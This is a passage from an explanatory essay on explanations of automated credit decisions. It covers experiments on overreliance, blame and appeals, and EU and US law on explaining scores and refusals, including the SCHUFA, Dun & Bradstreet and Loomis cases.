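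The study does not show that the explanations caused this. The researchers randomised who saw an explanation, but not how transparent, competent or responsible people thought the AI was. Someone who generally trusts computers might give high ratings on all three and also follow bad advice. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, below the 0.14 or so needed for statistical significance at the usual threshold with 200 people. The evidence better supports the conclusion that an officer's feeling of understanding a model is a poor sign that the officer will catch its mistakes.

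A bank would also be unlikely to use a model that was right only half the time. If the model were more accurate, following its advice more often could improve decisions overall but still leave people like B worse off, because the officer would be less likely to question its occasional mistakes.

Explanations can make AI advice less useful even to experienced people. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) describes research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed proposals for innovations. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, simple recommendations to pass or reject a proposal brought the evaluators' judgements closer to those of four experts, but adding an explanation written by a language model removed that improvement.

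The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who saw an explanation accepted fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the experts would have accepted. In lending, this would mean fewer bad loans and more refusals of people like B. The study's main weakness is that the researchers measured agreement with four experts, who may have been wrong about which proposals would succeed.

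The instructions people receive may matter as much as the explanations. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Lending is closer to B's case than judging car prices is, but the experiment did not test explanations, so it does not show whether an explanation would have helped the officers further.

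Matschak and colleagues suggest making people record their own judgement before they see an explanation. This is unlikely to be enough by itself, because their participants had already made a judgement before seeing the advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. The car-price task also gave people no outside evidence to check. But B's officer could ask the credit agency whether the default was real. An explanation that prompted the officer to ask would be more useful than one that only gave them more to think about.

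### What developers write when a policy tells them to explain

In most of these experiments, researchers designed the explanations, but at a bank, developers may do so. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written policy would help developers design good explanations. They recruited 194 graduate students from a course on software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had some work or research experience in data science.

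The students had to explain a system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each wrote general documentation for the system and an explanation of one patient's result, a task that took about eight hours.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave each of 124 students one of six versions of a policy. The short versions asked for clear, accessible documentation in plain language, and the long ones added detailed requirements. Some versions said the policy's purpose was to help people work with AI, some said it was to preserve people's dignity, and some gave no purpose. Neither the length nor the stated purpose made much difference. The students mostly used software they already knew, and 98 per cent of their explanations for individual patients included a picture with parts of the eye highlighted, often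 with no instructions for reading it. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

In the second experiment, another 70 students all received a long policy, and their grades depended on following it. They complied with more of the requirements, but often left out the two things B would most need from a bank. Only 20 per cent stated which personal data the system had used, and 47 per cent gave a way to report misuse or harm.

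The explanations for individual patients hardly became easier to understand. The researchers judged that 88 per cent of them required knowledge of machine learning in the first experiment, and 86 per cent in the second. Enforcement helped more with the general documentation, where students had to discuss possible harms and so had to think about how nurses would use the system. A few students did write good explanations for patients. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and to see an eye specialist urgently.

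The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparison among the six policies because enforcement was not the only difference. The students with enforced rules took the course in a different semester, and the researchers also told them who their readers were. No nurses or patients tested the explanations, and the students had no medical experts to consult. The results are good evidence that a policy alone does not teach developers to write for patients, but they do not show what would happen if a company also trained its developers or tested the explanations with the people who would receive them.

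### Choosing not to see the explanation

Even a good explanation has no effect if the user decides not to read it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this choice by asking people to act as loan officers for a real US lender. The 2,512 participants (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*) reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers who had each requested $10,000. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally.

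Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others a dollar if the loan was repaid. Before deciding, they could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation of it. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 per cent chose to see the prediction, but only about 45 per cent the explanation.

People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. When Chan pointed out that the explanation could be used to check fairness, these people were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it than people with a fixed bonus. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the information about race and gender with arbitrary details. These participants seem to have skipped the explanation to avoid learning that the profitable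 choice was discriminatory, rather than because they disliked explanations in general.

Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. The relative increase was 40.6 per cent, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. Most people still followed the AI, but this is some of the clearest evidence that an explanation can make people act on a problem in a model.

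Chan also let other people penalise the participants. These people took 13.3 per cent of the earnings of participants who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51 per cent higher for participants who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender influenced the prediction. The people imposing the penalties evidently did not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse, which fits the philosophical view that culpable ignorance does not excuse.

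A separate experiment found that people can also neglect explanations innocently, by failing to work out how useful they would be. An AI labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants would now know to distrust the label if the gap had caused it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose by 23.7 per cent when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

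An officer who already knew that B had never defaulted could make the same mistake by thinking an explanation was unnecessary, even though it would show whether the false default had caused the refusal.

Chan's participants worked online for small bonuses and had no career or legal duties to consider. A real loan officer might be more careful because of the law, or less careful because a manager rewards profitable lending. Either way, a bank that offers explanations should check how often its staff open them. It could also require staff to read the explanation before refusing an applicant, though they might still not question it.

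### Whom people blame

Lima and colleagues predicted in 2022 that explanations would shift blame from developers to AI systems. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested part of this prediction in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). Participants read vignettes, which are short invented stories, and then answered questions.

In the first study, 209 people in the US read about a technology firm whose AI rejected a job application from Taylor, a junior software developer. Some participants read that the AI gave no explanation, and others read that it had rejected Taylor for lack of experience or because she was a woman. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm deserved.

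The ordinary explanation made no detectable difference to any of the ratings. The discriminatory explanation increased blame of the developer and the firm, but not of the AI. The researchers then ran two medical studies with 406 and 538 participants, in which a hospital's AI wrongly gave Taylor low priority. Taylor received treatment in some versions and died in others. The results were similar, and an analysis of all three studies again found that an ordinary explanation had no effect on how much participants blamed anyone. Participants assigned more blame when Taylor died, especially to the hospital.

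How much people blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who wrote that the machine had made the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, while those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine blamed it very little. People in the group that emphasised the machine's role also blamed developers slightly more, so blaming the AI did not mean blaming its developers less.

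These results count against the prediction but do not rule it out. The hiring study had enough participants to detect only a medium-sized effect reliably, although the combined analysis could detect smaller ones. The explanations were also single sentences. "Taylor lacked experience" gives a cause for the decision and also seems to justify it. It might increase blame by making the AI look like an agent, and reduce it by making the decision look reasonable. If these two effects cancelled out, an experiment that measured only total blame would miss both.

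In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues gave people more experience with an AI before asking about blame. Across two studies, 911 participants looked at photographs of mushrooms and decided which were edible with the help of an app. They then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous, and rated blame from 1 to 7.

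| Study and explanation | Blame of the AI | Blame of oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (410 people): none | 4.15 | 5.34 |
| Study 1: Grad-CAM heat map and similar images | 3.72 | 5.53 |
| Study 2 (501 people): none | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| Study 2: Grad-CAM heat map | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Study 2: similar images | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Study 2: image regions labelled with concepts | 4.60 | 4.74 |

In the first study, people who had seen explanations blamed the AI less, the opposite of what Lima and colleagues predicted. The difference was small but statistically significant. In the second study, all three explanation groups again blamed the AI slightly less than the group without explanations, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The second study tested each type of explanation separately, not in the combination that had reduced blame in the first.

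The first result may have occurred because explanations gave people a better chance to notice a mistake, which made it harder to blame the app. If so, people should also have blamed themselves more, but neither study found a clear increase in self-blame. In the second study, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63), while blame of the AI was unrelated to self-blame. This does not suggest that people used the AI as a scapegoat.

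Participants had seen explanations for the mushrooms in the task, but the story about the friend did not include one for the poisonous mushroom. If the app had highlighted a patch of grass instead of the mushroom, people might have blamed themselves much more for trusting it.

Neither set of studies therefore supports the prediction that people blame AI systems more if the systems give explanations. A further prediction in the 2022 paper, that explanations could shift blame to the person the decision is about, remains largely untested. Lima and colleagues did not ask how much blame Taylor deserved for being rejected. The friend in the mushroom story was a victim who had received no explanation or advice on how to get a better result. In a better test, participants would learn that an applicant had received a counterfactual, failed to act on it and been refused again.

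The discriminatory explanations had the clearest effect. If people blame developers more when an explanation reveals discrimination, developers have a reason to choose explanations that hide it. Lima and colleagues raise this possibility but are partly reassured because merely adding an explanation did not reduce blame, so developers would have to hide the discrimination more deliberately. This reassurance is limited because a provider can often choose among many accurate explanations.

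### When people accept the decision

Researchers at University College Dublin reported in 2026 that explanations raised people's trust in unfavourable court decisions and made them less inclined to appeal.

Whether this helps accountability depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 10 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 30 people appeal, including 6 of the 10. With explanations, only 15 appeal. If those 15 still include the 6 who were wrongly refused, the explanations have saved everyone time and let reviewers concentrate on stronger cases. If they include only 3, the explanations have persuaded 3 people to accept a mistake. The bank would receive 15 appeals either way, so it could not tell from its complaint figures which had happened.

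The content of the explanation affects who appeals. "Your record shows a default" might discourage A, whose default is real, from a hopeless appeal about the facts, and encourage B to make a good one. "Your overall profile does not meet our criteria" might discourage both. Researchers could test this by explaining decisions they knew to be right or wrong, and checking whether the explanations reduced appeals mainly among people whose decisions were correct. They should also count actual appeals, since people do not always do what they say they will.

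Greater trust is therefore not a good measure of success by itself. An ombudsman or court that waits for complaints cannot review a decision that nobody complains about. Even a justified refusal may deserve a challenge. If A accepted that the default was real and stopped there, nobody would ask whether the bank's policy on old defaults was fair.

Decision-makers may also accept an AI's advice for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright studied real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely. Albright suggests that judges expect some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a defendant they release later commits a crime.

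This evidence is valuable because the judges were making real decisions with serious consequences, but their reasons are less clear than their actions. They might also have thought that the algorithm knew something they did not, or that the recommendation represented official policy. The study concerns recommendations, so it does not show whether adding an explanation would make judges more or less willing to disagree.

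If judges expect to escape blame by following an algorithm, they may be wrong, because the public may still blame them. In US survey experiments, people blamed a judge who followed an algorithm's bad advice at least as much as one who decided alone. Expecting to escape blame could nonetheless influence judges' decisions, particularly if they worry more about defending a disagreement with the algorithm than about what the average voter thinks.

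### What vignettes leave out

The people in a vignette study know much more than B. They read that an AI made the decision, and the questions they answer mention its developer. B has a letter from a bank, and may not know that a model was involved or that another company built it. If explanations protect developers by keeping them hidden, researchers will not detect this with a questionnaire that lists the developer as someone to blame.

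Participants can also give everyone the highest rating without giving anything up. Someone with a real complaint has limited time and money, and may have to choose whether to pursue the bank or the credit agency. An explanation could change that choice without changing how much the person blames each one.

The harm in these stories also happens to someone else, or only in the participant's imagination. Lima and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to punish others when they had lost out themselves. They also deliberately left "blame" undefined, so one participant might have meant anger and another that the firm should pay compensation. These ratings are useful for comparing people's reactions to different explanations, but they do not predict who will sue, complain or demand an apology.

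Blame can also change after people hear from those involved. Someone might blame the loan officer less after learning that the officer had no authority to override the score, or more after learning that the officer had ignored B's phone calls. A single questionnaire does not capture these changes. The penalties in Chan's experiment are closer to real consequences because they cost participants money, but the people imposing them were strangers to the borrowers.

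A lender could get better evidence by randomly sending refused applicants different accurate explanations, each with the same contact details for requesting a review. Researchers could then record who complained, whom they complained about, and how many wrong decisions the lender reversed. They would also need to check a sample of cases without complaints, or they would miss people who gave up because of the explanation they received.

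## What statutes and courts require to be explained

A lender with many accurate explanations to choose from can pick one that discourages complaints. EU and US law limit that choice in different ways. EU law lets people ask how an automated decision about them was made. US federal law gives no general right of this kind, but it requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit.

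### The duties in EU law

Articles 15 and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, cover automated decisions in any field. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers only consumer credit and takes effect through each member state's own law. Article 86 of the AI Act covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness.

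| Provision | Trigger | What the person can get | Who must provide it | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, and a chance to state their view and contest the decision | The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) | 25 May 2018 |
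| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request for information about such a decision | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences | The controller | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness check that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; a chance to respond; a review | The creditor | 20 November 2026 |
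| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision that relies on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect until 2 December 2027 |

Article 22 also prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22 does not apply if a human makes the decision, but the credit directive and Article 86 can still apply. If a loan officer weighs each file and sometimes lends despite a low score, the bank may owe nothing under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but it would still owe a refused applicant an explanation under the credit directive.

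### Whether the AI Act's delay covers Article 86

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, changed the AI Act's timetable shortly before most of the Act was due to apply. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of the organisations that make or use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not on the list of exceptions, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the consolidated version of Article 113, gives that date.

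It is still unclear what an applicant can demand today, because Article 86 applies to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that makes such systems high-risk has been postponed. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that if lawmakers had wanted to delay Article 86, they would have added it to the exceptions when they rewrote the dates. The applicant's reading fits the timetable better, but the lender's is plausible enough that a court will probably have to decide.

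The Act also has a grace period for high-risk systems already in use. Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amending law clarified the scope of this period. An older credit model may stay outside the Act until its developers significantly change its design. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for consumer loans it may add little to the credit directive.

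### The dispute over a right to explanation in the GDPR

Before any of these cases reached the EU's highest court, academics disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

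In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a single decision. The GDPR mentions explaining a single decision only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create rights. The European Parliament had proposed putting this kind of explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it obtains someone's data. There is usually no decision to explain at that stage, so they concluded that the phrase could refer only to the system in general.

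Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, answered that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated. For example, Applicant B, the high earner with a false default on record, could work out the reason for the refusal from the loan table and B's own file. This works only if the general description is detailed. A statement that the bank "uses statistical methods to assess income and payment history" also describes the system in general, but it would not help B.

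Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had the stronger argument from the drafting history. The Court of Justice of the European Union later gave more weight to the purpose of the information, and its interpretation was closer to that of Selbst and Powles.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to pay and sells them to banks, shops and phone companies. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It sent several replies but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, she then complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who found SCHUFA's answers sufficient. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice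 whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

SCHUFA said that it only supplied a probability and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank about the logic, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to answer. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on the organisation that can fulfil it. This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, at least when a number from one organisation largely determines what another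 does.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what "meaningful information" means

The SCHUFA judgment left open how much an agency had to reveal. That question arose in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her finances inadequate. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough about the logic involved in the check. When she tried to enforce that ruling, Vienna's city authorities refused because they considered that the agency had already told her enough. She challenged the refusal, and Vienna's administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

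In February 2025, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not require any particular method.

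The reasoning relied on the rights in Article 22 to state one's view and contest a decision. People can't exercise these rights effectively if they don't know what produced the decision. A technically complete reply is therefore inadequate if the person cannot use it.

The Court required trade secret claims to be decided case by case. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law cannot automatically exclude the right because a trade secret is involved.

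### The German judgments of 21 October 2026

These rulings left German courts to decide what proof an applicant needs that a score decided the outcome, and how much the agency must explain. In 2014, under an earlier data protection law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula and weights secret. According to Blasek (2025), people in practice still received a good deal of general information and a rough outline of the method, such as "logistic regression", but were not told which facts counted or how much.

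Lower courts disagreed. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, ruled that people were entitled to know which data affected their score, how, and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a defence. Two months later OLG Nürnberg, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), stressed that the mere possibility that a score had influenced a company was not enough to make the scoring an automated decision.

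The Federal Court of Justice took up both questions in four cases, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023 with a table of the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of these letters, in which SCHUFA rated types of data, such as past payment problems and the length of the credit history, on a scale of plus and minus signs. For enquiries from the same bank, the claimant's estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain the variation.

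The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that affected the scores "most strongly" and to explain how informative the scores were. The Federal Court set those orders aside and sent the cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, but *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the Federal Court's reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

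SCHUFA won mainly because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether a score had harmed the claimant. The Federal Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the calculation only if another company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. This may exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person concerned and never sends to companies. The Federal Court also found the Dresden court's phrase "most strongly" too vague to enforce, and found no right under the GDPR to an explanation of how scientifically sound a score is.

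The court then made harm much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliated one, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. According to Pfitzer, the judges expressly departed from the stricter approach of six appeal courts, including Nuremberg. They reasoned that a right under EU law must be usable in practice, and applicants cannot see a bank's internal procedures. SCHUFA's side pointed out that banking law requires banks to make their own credit assessments. The court replied that this duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score.

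If the score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed them against one another. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same person. The judges rejected its general claim that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. SCHUFA can still ask a court or regulator to protect particular information, as the Court of Justice had said.

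Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption because it stops banks and SCHUFA from sending applicants back and forth between them. She objects that people can see how the system works only after they have lost a loan or a flat, so a right meant to give them control over their data now only limits the damage. This is a fair criticism for someone who wants to know how the scoring works before applying for a mortgage. It matters less for false entries, because the GDPR separately gives everyone the right to see the data an organisation holds about them and to have errors corrected, even if they have not been refused anything.

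The judgments concern letters from 2023. SCHUFA began introducing a new score with twelve criteria in spring 2026, and a new German rule on scoring, Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The consumer federation vzbv, in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), calls the rule the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring and expects it to make the transparency requirements more specific. The industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that a draft banned the use of address data without exception and would not provide the promised legal certainty. The Federal Court's reading of the GDPR still matters because a national law cannot take away a right under an EU regulation.

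### The Uber fine

Regulators can also act against automated decisions without waiting for an individual to sue. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions about its drivers. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated on the case. Its statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), traces the case to a complaint that a human rights association made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

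Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended accounts temporarily when it detected signs of fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers gave a driver low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money on the platform. Uber disputes the findings. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it maintains that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

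Uber received this fine for deactivating drivers automatically, not for explaining the decisions badly. It had already received a separate €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. Even a perfect explanation would not have made the deactivations lawful if none of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. Similarly, a bank's accurate letter to a refused applicant does not replace a person with the authority to reconsider the case.

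### What an EU lender would owe applicant B

The bank calculated B's score of 30 with its own model, and an officer who had never seen the model signed the refusal. If the officer simply followed the score, B has a strong argument that the decision was solely automated, because European data protection authorities do not accept a token human signature as real involvement. The bank would have to explain a solely automated decision under Article 15(1)(h) if B asked.

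After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the explanation would have to cover what the bank actually did with B's data. An adequate answer might read: "We considered your income and your credit record. Your income counted in your favour, but our records show a default. You scored 30 and needed 50. With a clean record, you would have scored 60 and received the loan." If a German court applied the Federal Court's reasoning to the bank, the bank would also have to explain how it weighs income against defaults. It would not have to send B the full formula.

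If the officer did exercise judgement, B could rely on the national law that implements the credit directive. If B asked, the bank would have to explain the assessment, hear B's side and review the refusal. The directive also requires lenders to tell refused applicants about these rights when automated processing was involved, so B should learn of them from the refusal. The review is valuable because an explanation under the GDPR would not by itself get B the loan.

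B may need the ordinary right of access more than any of these. It entitles B to a copy of the recorded data, including the false default, and B can then demand a correction. If the default came from a credit agency's database, the directive also requires the bank to identify the database. The agency would have to correct the entry. But a database entry is not an assessment of B, so the agency would owe B an explanation under the SCHUFA judgment only if it had also supplied a score that the bank relied on heavily.

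Applicant A, whose default is genuine, would get the same kind of explanation and could also ask for a review. None of these provisions clearly obliges the bank to justify its policy of refusing everyone who has defaulted, so A might learn how much the default counted but not why it should count that much.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

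The reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones and must reflect what it actually considered. Regulation B expressly bars lenders from giving "you did not reach our qualifying score" or "our internal policy" as reasons. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why that factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough.

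Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can pick the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender can use the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Other methods that give similar results are acceptable. The choice of comparison can change which reasons come first, as the choice of reference case can for Shapley values, and the applicant need not know which comparison the lender used.

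The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its model is too complex to understand. In 2023, it added that lenders cannot tick the closest reason on the government's sample form if that reason does not describe what happened. If a lender cut someone's credit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

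The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and its priorities have changed considerably since it wrote the circulars, so lenders and applicants should check that a circular is still in force before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons applies either way, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complex models.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a duty that suits B especially well. If a lender refuses an applicant based even partly on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. If the applicant disputes something, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate.

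A US lender would therefore have to tell B that the default was the principal reason for the refusal, and identify the bureau if the default came from one. Telling B only that the score was too low would break the rules. The lender would not have to reveal the score table, the threshold of 50 or that a clean record would have been enough. B could get a fuller explanation in the EU, but the US lender would have to give the reason, or at least offer it, even if B did not know that a right to explanation exists. For someone with a false entry on file, a short automatic notice may be more useful than a fuller explanation available on request.

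### Loomis, the Houston teachers and state laws

No comparable federal statute generally requires public authorities to explain their algorithms, so people have relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures. This right applies to the actions of public bodies, not those of private banks.

A Wisconsin judge saw a high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool used in criminal justice, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the tool's owner kept its method secret. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the information used to calculate the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the score had not determined the sentence. But the court required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn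 judges about the tool's secrecy and other limitations.

The court was right that access to the inputs lets a defendant find false entries, and B would benefit from the same access. But Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed those inputs, so he could not contest an unreasonable weighting or check the calculation.

In 2017, a federal court allowed a due process claim by Houston teachers to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their performance ratings were correct. Their school district, which could fire teachers with low ratings, used a private company's statistical model of how much their pupils' test scores had improved. The company kept its software secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the ratings. The court did not order the company to reveal its method. It pointed out that the district could protect both the teachers and the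 trade secret by not using unverifiable ratings to fire people. The district settled later that year and agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of ratings they could not verify.

The two cases differ partly because the Wisconsin court thought a person needed to check only that the inputs were accurate, while the Houston court thought teachers needed to be able to verify the calculation itself, since one mistake in it could affect many other teachers' ratings. Neither case created a national rule, because Loomis binds only Wisconsin's courts and the Houston case ended before trial.

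States have since started to fill the gap. California's privacy regulator completed rules in September 2025 that will let people ask businesses about automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans, including the logic of the system and how the business used its output. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to prepare. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold because a federal financial privacy law already covers it, so the rules may not help B.

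Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required deployers of high-risk systems to tell people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, let them correct wrong data and offer them an appeal, with human review if possible. These duties would have fitted B's case closely. But in 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026 to reconsider its contents, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a lender's current duties in Colorado.

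In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so those laws still apply unless a court blocks them, Congress overrides them or the state changes them.

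## Explanations as compliance and as evidence in liability claims

EU law gives applicant B a right to an explanation but does not specify how to produce one. A bank could attach a SHAP chart to every refusal letter and consider its duty met. A court might disagree, and even a chart that satisfied the court might not help B claim compensation for the false default.

### What legal experts thought of four explanations

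*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked GDPR specialists to assess explanations of two loan refusals. The researchers contacted about thirty people, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

In the scenario, a bank used a random forest trained on German credit data, with an accuracy of about 82 per cent. The bank refused loans to two customers, one who really was a bad risk and one who was not. Every expert saw a global SHAP chart of the features that mattered most across all customers, and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of two counterfactuals, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE. One rule gave the conditions behind the refusal, and the other gave conditions that would have led to a loan.

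The global chart did worst because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert could not see how to build a coherent argument from it. The experts were evenly divided on whether a customer could use the local SHAP chart to contest the refusal. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help, and one expert pointed out that customers could use them to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. But the experts generally found both the local chart and the counterfactuals inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. They disagreed most about the LORE rules, which some found clear and others hardly helpful.

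In the interviews, several experts asked for plain text alongside the charts, and two wanted the bank to add a justification. One complained that the arguments a person would want to make "are not the lines of argumentation that are in most of these". State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, and concluded that compliance depends largely on whether an explanation lets people exercise their rights.

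The experts gave nearly the same answers about the correct refusal and the mistaken one. That is reasonable as a legal standard, because a bank writing to refused customers does not know which refusals are mistakes.

Nine people are too few to rank the methods, and only four of them assessed LORE. The researchers also asked them to answer the questionnaire as the bank's legal adviser, which may be why they saw no conflict of interest between bank and customer when answering it. Some did see a conflict in the interviews, where they could also give their own views.

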